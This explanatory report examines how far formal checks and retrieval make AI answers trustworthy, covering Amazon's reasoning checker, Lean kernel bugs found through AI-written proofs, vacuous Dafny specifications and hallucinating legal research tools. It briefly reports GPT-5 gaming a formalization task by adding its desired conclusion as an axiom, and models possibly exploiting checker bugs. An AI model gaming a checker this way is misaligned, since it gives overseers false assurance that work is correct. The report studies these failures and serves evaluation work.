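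| FACTS Grounding, passage by passage | 95.0% | 15.2% | 90.4% | 70.6% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole answer | 83.8% | 49.1% | 78.3% | 87.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 21.1% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| RefChecker | 91.9% | 24.6% | 86.3% | 76.0% |
| MiniCheck | 88.5% | 34.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| *Approve nothing* | 100% | 0% | – | 0% |
| *Approve everything* | 67.0% | 100% | 67.0% | 100% |

Only Amazon's system and LINC reached the 99 per cent target. LINC made one wrong approval but failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases. Those failures count as non-approvals, so they can't reduce its measured soundness.

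The best method depends on the penalty *L* for a wrong approval, when a right approval earns one point and anything else earns none. On these results, SelfCheckGPT scores highest when *L* is between one and about five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking when it is between about five and 11, and LINC when it is between 11 and 75. Above 75, it is better to approve nothing. Amazon's system never comes first. The comparison is rough because LINC's lead depends on one error and a vetted policy model would probably help Amazon's system. It also leaves out the value of the explanations that come with a rejection, which are an important part of Amazon's case.

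### How the mix of answers changes the result

About a third of the items in the test were wrong or incomplete, and a real chatbot could do much better or worse. The table shows what would happen if the system kept approving 14.9 per cent of correct answers and 1.8 per cent of the others.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Right approvals per 1,000 answers | Wrong approvals per 1,000 answers | Precision | Measured soundness |
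|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 142 | 0.9 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 33% (the test) | 100 | 5.9 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 30 | 14 | 68% | 98.6% |

If 80 per cent of the chatbot's answers were wrong, about a third of the approved answers would be wrong, yet measured soundness would be close to 99 per cent. An operator therefore needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong before interpreting an approval. The error rate could rise if, for example, the airline changed its policy and the chatbot kept using the old one.

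At the other extreme, a good chatbot makes any checker look sound. If 99 per cent of a chatbot's answers were correct, a checker that approved everything would have a measured soundness of 99 per cent. If 5 per cent of the answers were wrong, a checker could approve a fifth of the wrong ones and still score 99 per cent. A high score therefore doesn't generally show that a checker approves almost no wrong answers, although Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) write in an earlier version of the paper that soundness above 99 per cent indicates "a near-zero false positive rate".

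The two approval rates may not stay constant either. An and colleagues made most of the faulty answers by mechanical changes, which they acknowledge may not resemble language models' mistakes. Testing each item three times also gives less information than testing three times as many items. The ten wrong approvals could have come from as few as four different items.

### Why three translations share mistakes

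By default, the system in the paper gives a definite verdict only if all three translations support the same claim. It compares them with a solver, so differences in wording don't matter. A translation can also support a claim without being equivalent to it. For example, if one model translates an answer as "anyone may enter in the low season", that supports another model's "a senior may enter in the low season", because the first entails the second.

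Requiring agreement reduced the share of wrong answers that the system approved from 4.8 to 1.8 per cent. If three independent checks each approved 4.8 per cent of wrong answers, all three would approve the same one only

0.048<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0001

of the time, or about 0.01 per cent. The observed rate is more than 150 times as high. Recall shows a similar pattern. It fell from 28.0 to 14.9 per cent, but with three independent checks it would have fallen to about 2 per cent. The three translations tend to succeed on the same items and fail on the same items.

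One likely reason is that the translators all use the same policy model. If it omits the rule that applications must arrive within 90 days, three perfect translations of "You can still apply after 100 days" could all be judged Valid, and adding a fourth translator would not help. The translators may also misread the same ambiguous phrase or follow the same misleading description of a variable. Vetting can correct faulty rules and descriptions, but reducing mistakes in reading the answer requires better or more varied translators.

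Agreement is even weaker evidence when one model produces all the translations. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), Hou, Erata and colleagues, three of them at AWS, had a small model translate each problem ten times and grouped the logically equivalent translations. A translation from the largest group was correct 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with 24.1 per cent for one chosen at random. Translations by different models should share fewer mistakes than repeated translations by one model, so this result probably understates the value of Amazon's approach.

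### Amazon's case for approving so little

An and colleagues accept low recall in order to avoid wrong approvals, and say it leads to more deferrals rather than more failures. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for a loan at 0 per cent interest, the bank may face many costly claims. If the checker fails to approve a correct answer, the bank can have the chatbot revise it or pass the question to an employee.

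How well this works depends on how many unapproved answers the system can turn into approved ones. In one experiment with human-vetted policies from six businesses, a language model used the checker's feedback to revise each answer that the checker hadn't approved. The share of Valid answers rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds of revision. Within five rounds, the model turned 83 per cent of Invalid answers and 69 per cent of Satisfiable ones into Valid answers. It succeeded with only 25 per cent of ambiguous translations and none of the Impossible cases, because those problems often lie in the policy model rather than the answer.

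Even after revision, more than half of the answers would still need to go to an employee or some other fallback. On the ConditionalQA items, where nobody had vetted the policies, the share of approved answers rose only from 10.5 to 23.6 per cent after ten rounds of revision.

The checker itself determined which revised answers were Valid, so the increase doesn't show that they were correct. Revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to be approved. If it had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of approval at each of ten checks, it would pass at least one about one time in six. Real revisions aren't independent, and the feedback should remove many errors, but an operator can't assume that the error rate for a single check applies to the whole process.

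Amazon's caution helped on the 14 unanswerable questions, which provide a small outside test because people had labelled them. After up to ten rounds, Amazon's system had approved an answer to one. When three model judges provided both the feedback and the verdict, they approved answers to nine, and three more lenient methods approved answers to all 14.

The three translations also add an average of 5 to 15 seconds to each check. The developers say that tables, cross-references, unclear pronouns and unstated time limits can cause errors in the formulas. The product supports only US English. AWS warns that it doesn't protect against prompt injection, so customers need a separate filter for malicious text.

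### What the advertising says

AWS is less careful in its advertising than in its documentation. In the launch announcement, it promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow business rules, without mentioning translation errors. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure of up to 99 per cent and offers "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". But a figure below 100 per cent for the whole system can only be a measured rate. The mathematical guarantee applies to the solver's step, and AWS needs ordinary testing to measure how often the translation is right.

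The word "accuracy" is also misleading. It normally means the share of all decisions that are right, which was about 42 per cent in the published test, whereas approving everything would have scored 67 per cent. "Accuracy at detecting correct responses" sounds more like recall, the share of correct answers that the system recognises, which was 14.9 per cent. Only measured soundness reached 99 per cent in the paper's main results. AWS may have based its advertisement on a different test, since it launched the product three months before the first version of the paper appeared. Even so, a customer who expects the system to recognise 99 per cent of correct answers is likely to be disappointed.

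Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, is more open about the difficulty. He told Werner (2026), in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, that the product lets customers "prove correctness for their own AI outputs". But he also named getting autoformalization right as one of the field's biggest challenges, along with getting people to agree on what their rules mean.

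In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a separate service that checks the actions of AI agents. To explain why agents need proofs, AWS vice president Shawn Bice gave the example of an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day, where an error rate of 1 per cent could strand 1,000 travellers (Faye, 2026, *AWS executives*). If an airline's chatbot gave 100,000 answers a day and the rates from the ConditionalQA test held, Automated Reasoning checks would wrongly approve about 590 of them, or about 90 if only 5 per cent of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

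## What does a machine-checked proof establish in mathematics and software?

Formal guarantees are strongest in mathematics and programming, where people can write a formal statement once, examine it for as long as they like, and leave the proof to software. An airline's chatbot, by contrast, needs a new translation for every answer, and nobody can check them all by hand. Language models have made formal guarantees much easier to obtain in these two fields, but those guarantees still depend on the statement and the checker. In 2026, researchers found serious faults in both.

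### How Lean checks a proof that a model wrote

In Lean, every statement is a *type*, roughly a category of objects, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Suppose *h* is a proof of "P and Q", and a model has to prove "Q and P". It can propose a pair containing the second half of *h* followed by the first half. The kernel works out the type of each piece. The second half proves Q and the first half proves P, so the pair has the type "Q and P", which matches the theorem, and the kernel accepts the proof. If the model had kept the halves in their original order, the pair would have had the type "P and Q", and the kernel would have rejected it. The proof of a deep theorem is the same kind of object, but much larger.

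People and models usually write shorter commands, which another part of Lean expands into such objects. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), calls this part "untrusted by design" because the kernel checks every object it produces. The model doesn't have to be trusted either, for the same reason. *Prediction* (2025), an essay on the economics of verification, argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, since the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

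This division of labour has made formal proofs much faster to produce. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

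### When the kernel accepted a false proof

*Prediction* also describes the checker as a small, verified program that would be "virtually impossible" to fool. Lean's official kernel was small but nobody had verified it, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof.

The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, the claim that any positive whole number eventually becomes 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, in which Lean detected no gaps. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of *False*, a statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from *False*, so the same trick could have proved the Collatz conjecture as well as its opposite.

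The bug was in how the kernel handled certain definitions nested inside others. If a definition had an argument it never used, the kernel discarded the argument before checking that it made sense, and a nonsensical one could let someone prove *False*. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, also accepted the disproof. That version had an unrelated bug that let through a certain kind of expression, and the disproof happened to have that kind of expression in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

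In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that people had found errors that got past the kernels of many proof assistants, including Isabelle, an older rival of Lean. But he didn't know of a case in which an independent checker had caught one. Two days later de Moura gave counterexamples. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. A second checker is therefore useful, but a wrong proof can still pass both if each has a bug that accepts it.

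Proofs that Lean has already accepted may still be correct after a fault like this is found, but there is no reason to rely on them until someone rechecks them with a corrected kernel. Rechecking takes computing time but no new mathematics. Such faults matter more for proofs by models than for proofs by people, because all the kernel bugs that de Moura describes require someone to send the kernel an unusual definition directly. A mathematician would be unlikely to do that by accident, but a model that tries thousands of approaches until the kernel accepts one might well find such a bug, even if nobody intended it to.

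Mistakes in the software around the kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a bogus proof a few lines long with Lean's blue tick marks beside it. The proof exploited an error in a function that extracts parts of a text, and the error affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The kernel's logic was not at fault, but a user who looked only at the tick marks would have been deceived.

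*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that have come with Lean since October 2026. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved it *consistent*. This means everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory, so it can't accept a proof of *False* unless set theory contains a contradiction. Mathematicians can't prove that set theory has no contradiction without assuming something stronger, but a contradiction there would threaten most of mathematics.

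This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also contain bugs. To reduce that risk, Lean's developers used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

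### What people had to confirm about the Riemann hypothesis

A month later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function has a real part of exactly ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which these kernels could check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

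The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were both correct. Nobody had read the proof; people instead worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Buzzard gives a tempting but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

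for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* ≠ *c<sup>n</sup>*.

Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no valid proof of it exists. People therefore tend to discover mistakes that make a theorem false when the proof fails, but mistakes that make it easier to prove are more dangerous because the proof succeeds.

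The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there. The formal version has a clause excluding the point *s* = 1, which most textbooks omit. The clause is there because zeta is undefined at that point, but a Lean function has to return a value for every input.

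Other theorems are much harder to state. When Buzzard wrote, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for a classification, since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false and unprovable. A proof would be poor evidence if a mistake in the statement could make the theorem weaker, because the weaker theorem might still be provable.

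**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same result. Compiling a proof can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A Lean file can contain a valid proof of a different statement from the one in the paper. OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of their theorems. In about 38 of those cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw both could easily have assumed it did. To rule this out for the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement,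 and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

**Is the proof valid?** The answer depends on the axioms as well as the checker. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, including the conclusion they want to prove, as GPT-5 did in the experiments on formalization gaming. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) found that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and another checker, nanoda, accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on. Others ran con-leche, con-ron and further checkers on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

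On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein put it through six kernels in a five-hour run, and all six accepted it.

This guarantee depends on unusually few assumptions. An error would have to go undetected by several kernels written by different authors in different languages, two of which have their own correctness proofs. The remaining assumptions, such as the consistency of set theory, are ones mathematicians routinely make. At about the same time, a human author's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared online, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

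The certificate doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of several models. Its second version has 265 pages and relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, although the Lean proof has no such gaps. The certificate is enough for a mathematician who wants to use the theorem, but anyone who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to wait for the explanation.

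### How crash tests became theorems

Most programs have no exact written specification comparable to Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, worked around this by starting from existing tests.

The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for security bugs by *fuzzing*. A small test program passes semi-random input to a software library, and any crash reveals a bug. Fuzzing is effective but can't try every input, because the number of possible files smaller than 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

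Claude replaced the sampling with proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope as 239 test programs for 123 libraries. Each theorem has roughly this form:

for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program, running on *x* in the modelled computer, exits normally.

Exiting normally rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers write into their own code. Attackers can often exploit memory errors, such as writing beyond the space reserved for a program's data. This specification suits almost any program, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. In some cases the first attempt at a proof failed because the code had a bug, and Claude had to patch it before the theorem became true. Some of these bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

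*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a result that averages about 1.5 million lines per library. By comparison, verifying the seL4 kernel took people about 20 person-years. This comparison makes Claude's result look somewhat more impressive than it is, because seL4's proof establishes much more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that seL4's proof shows that about 8,700 lines of code do exactly what a detailed specification requires.

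The theorems cover only the library functions that the test programs call, and only in the ways those programs call them. An application that uses a library differently, passes it a larger file or runs several threads at once gets no guarantee. The modelled computer has a RISC-V processor and a simplified Linux, while most servers and laptops have other kinds of processor and run different compiled code. Where Claude patched a bug, the theorem applies to the patched version, and users of the old version are still exposed to the bug.

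The most important limit of a machine-checked proof is that it establishes only the property stated in the theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a password checker that never crashes satisfies a no-crash theorem even if it accepts every password.

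### Is the proof about the program that runs?

Proofs about software commonly cover only the source code, which leaves the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, in the trusted base. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this gap by proving things about compiled code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the gap as a reason for working with compiled programs. His project has a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a processor family much more widely used than RISC-V. The disadvantage of working with compiled programs is that a new version of the program, or a different compiler, needs a new proof.

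Sometimes the proof covers a different program from the one people use. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used library for compressing files, from the language C into Lean and proved the result correct for every input. The proof covers only the Lean version, so it doesn't make the C version on millions of computers any safer.

The gap can widen when a model describes a program instead of converting it. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of Raft, the general method that Etcd uses. The description passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In that test, descriptions by leading models scored close to 100 per cent for grammar but only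 about 46 per cent for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus would rather have a fixed, preferably verified, program do the translation. An easier safeguard is to run the description and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, which can reveal differences but can't prove there are none.

A machine-checked proof is easier to judge when its developers list what readers must trust. The Ethereum Foundation does this for a proof about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Its list includes the formal description of the RISC-V processor, the software that translates this description and SP1's rules into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms.

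### A verified program that returns the wrong maximum

Even a proof about the right program can prove too little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the task "return the maximum of a list of numbers" in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the required result as a postcondition, and Dafny uses the solver Z3 to check that the code always meets it.

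In one version of the task, someone has written a good definition of a correct maximum, but the program has no postcondition, so Dafny doesn't check the result against that definition. Dafny still checks other properties, such as whether the program always finishes, and approves it. In another version, the postcondition refers to a definition called MaxCorrect, but the definition accepts any non-negative number. The program returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], and Dafny approves that too.

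Better definitions can still be too weak. The table shows what several possible postconditions for the result *r* would allow.

| Postcondition | A wrong result it allows for [5, 3, 7] |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| *r* ≥ 0 | 0 |
| *r* is at least as large as every number in the list | 1,000 |
| *r* is in the list | 5 |
| *r* is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | None |

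The last postcondition allows only one result for any non-empty list. If *r* and *t* both satisfied it, then *r* ≥ *t* because *t* is in the list, and *t* ≥ *r* because *r* is in the list, so they are equal. Few real programs have a specification this short and this easy to show complete.

Vempaty and colleagues then measured how often models produce weak certificates. They rebuilt an earlier system that has a model write Dafny code and then converts the code into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and tested the system on three sets of programming exercises.

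| Exercises | Programs that Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Dafny verified 99 per cent of this system's programs, but almost 95 per cent of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition. The likely cause is the example in the original prompt, which also lacks a postcondition. It contains test cases that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. About 93 per cent of the programs passed HumanEval's standard tests, but the proofs added little to this evidence that the programs were correct.

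Proofs outside the 1.9 per cent may still establish something, because a postcondition such as "the result equals twice the input" is meaningful without referring to a separate definition. A program could also refer to a definition that is true of everything and so rules nothing out. Vempaty and colleagues emphasise that their check, which takes less than a hundredth of a second, looks only for a reference and can't determine whether a specification is good. The 5.3 per cent is probably more telling, since a program without any postcondition has no proof that its result is right.

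Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component that doesn't refer to a separate specification. It writes Dafny code and converts it into Rust. On one set of exercises, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a fully verified program, but 124 of those (11.5 per cent) failed tests the system hadn't seen. On a harder set, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.8 per cent) failed. The most obvious explanation is a weak specification, but they note that the conversion to Rust or the tests could also be wrong.

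Further checks give more direct evidence about the specifications. On the harder set, 1,316 programs were verified and also passed the tests. The researchers turned their postconditions into small programs, to see whether they accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones, and applied three other checks. Only 535 of the 1,316, or 41 per cent, passed all four. Since the code of the rest had worked in the tests, the fault presumably lay mostly in the specifications.

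A certificate can also be worthless because its assumptions are impossible to satisfy. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus take from another study, a model had to formalize the false step "3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51". The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false conclusion. A developer can guard against this by requiring an example that satisfies all the assumptions. That check doesn't catch a specification that can be satisfied but leaves out something the user needs.

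### Asking the user to confirm the specification

The person who requests a program is usually in the best position to decide what it is for, but most users can't read Dafny or Lean. Astrogator, a 2025 system, gives them something more readable. It works with Ansible, a language administrators use to write instructions for setting up computers.

The user's request is expressed as a query in a formal language designed to resemble English, and the user confirms that the query matches what they want. A language model writes the Ansible code. Astrogator then works out the code's effects, using symbols that each stand for many possible situations, and compares those effects with the query. A knowledge base supplies technical details that vary between computer systems, so the user doesn't have to include them in the query.

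In tests on 21 programming tasks, Astrogator verified 83 per cent of the correct programs and identified 92 per cent of the incorrect ones. As with Amazon's checker, the share of approved programs that are correct depends on what fraction of the model's programs are correct. At these rates, that share would be at least 91 per cent if half of the model's programs were correct, but it could be as low as 54 per cent if only a tenth were.

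A readable query language is feasible for Ansible because Ansible is a narrow language, but designing one for software in general would be much harder. The user also has to notice what is missing from the query. An administrator who forgot to ask for a firewall could read the query carefully, find every line correct, and end up with a verified program that leaves the computer open to attack.

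## Does retrieving documents guarantee a true answer?

Few questions people ask a language model come with a formal specification that a program could check the answer against. Developers of tools for law, medicine and customer service therefore more often give the model documents to answer from, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). RAG can reduce errors considerably, but it doesn't guarantee that the documents are true or that the answer follows from them.

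### From a question to a cited answer

A typical system works in five steps.

1. *Index.* Software divides the documents into passages and stores a list of numbers for each one, calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. *Search.* The software converts the question into numbers in the same way and picks the closest passages, sometimes with the help of a keyword search.
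3. *Insert.* It adds those passages to the model's prompt, next to the question.
4. *Answer.* The model writes an answer.
5. *Cite.* The model or a separate program attaches links to the passages.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare retrieving documents to an open-book exam. A model may have seen the year of an obscure court case once in training, or never, but a search can find it in a legal database.

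Let *D* be the retrieved text and *C* a claim in the answer. If *D* entails *C*, then *C* is true whenever *D* is true. If *D* is false, *C* may be true or false. For example, an old help page with the right telephone number and the wrong deadline entails one true claim and one false one. A guarantee that *C* is true therefore needs two assumptions, that *D* is true and that *D* entails *C*. The five steps establish neither, because the search looks for passages that resemble the question and the model is free to write something else. In the bereavement fare case, a system could go wrong at any of these points:

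| Point of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The help page is out of date. |
| Search | The system finds the page on bereavement fares but misses the sentence that excludes completed travel. |
| Conflict | Two pages give different deadlines, and the model picks one. |
| Reading | The page requires an application before the end of travel, and the model writes "after". |
| Citation | The answer is right, but the link leads to a page about baggage. |

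### Is the answer in the passages?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved passages as *sufficient* for a question if they contain enough information to give it a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Passages that contradict each other are insufficient unless they also show which one applies.

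The definition deliberately allows the plausible answer to be false, because a system in use has no answer key to check it against. For example, an outdated help page counts as sufficient context for a question about a deadline, even if the deadline it gives is wrong.

Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify whether passages were sufficient to answer a question, and it agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples. They then tested several models from 2024, which sometimes answered wrongly even with sufficient passages, and usually did so more often than they abstained. With insufficient passages, the leading models still gave correct answers 35 to 62 per cent of the time, although the passages didn't support those answers. This was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training, though some questions also allowed a lucky guess.

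Retrieval also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84 per cent of questions when it had no documents and 52 per cent when it had them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100 to 19 per cent. Overall accuracy rose, but the models often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained.

A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those most likely to be. This increased the share of correct answers, among those the system gave, by 2 to 10 per cent. The method does not come with a proven limit on errors. Proving one would require a statistical method, which would make its own assumptions.

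### How "hallucination-free" legal tools performed in 2024

Legal publishers were among the first to market retrieval as a cure for hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested these claims on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

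The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools, so that they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exams, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

People with legal training graded every response. A response was *accurate* if it was correct and cited law that supported it. It was *hallucinated* if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It was *incomplete* if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without sources. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, gave the same grade to 85 per cent of a sample of 48 responses.

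| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because so many of its answers were incomplete. Without those, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

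The causes of hallucinations differed between products. Magesh and colleagues traced 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations at least partly to a poor search and 38 per cent to law that didn't apply, such as an overruled case. For Westlaw, 61 per cent involved reasoning errors, often about relevant passages. A better search would not have prevented one of these errors, in which the tool misidentified a company's announcement about its customers' intellectual property as a ruling by the court.

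LexisNexis's claim was true in a narrow sense, because its links usually led to real documents. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to the same famous case in every answer would also satisfy the claim. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the tests and wrote that its promise was "not perfection", only that all linked citations were hallucination-free.

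The questions were meant to be hard, so the rates don't measure how often lawyers received a wrong answer in ordinary work. Still, they show that retrieval had not solved the problem, although the advertising had suggested it had.

### Legal research since then

The products have changed since 2024, but newer tests don't show that the problem is gone. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all 50 US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state had a particular unemployment insurance rule. They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build. The reference answers came from a survey that takes lawyers at the US Department of Labor more than six months to compile.

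| Tool | All answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool found most of the rules, but half of those it reported didn't exist. Lexis+ AI missed more than two-thirds of the rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Westlaw because the researchers had to shorten the background to each question to fit its tool's 300-character limit.

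The last row is there because the official survey also contained errors. It listed ten states with laws that let unemployed people draw benefits while starting a business. STARA found nine of those and five more, including active programmes in Maryland and Vermont. A system that retrieved the survey and reproduced it perfectly would have wrongly reported that Maryland had no such programme. Afane and colleagues rechecked only STARA's apparent errors, so its corrected score of 92 per cent isn't comparable with the two commercial scores.

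AI did better in an October 2025 test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, which compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal tools with lawyers. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four AI products scored within four points of one another and were more accurate than the lawyers. However, the 200-question test included none of the market leaders, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then didn't want its results published. If vendors can withdraw bad scores, the published ones will look better than the market as a whole.

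False citations keep reaching the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count doesn't measure how often AI makes errors, and it may be rising because more people use AI. Most of the cases known to Afane and colleagues involved consumer chatbots rather than legal research products. But in October 2026 a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

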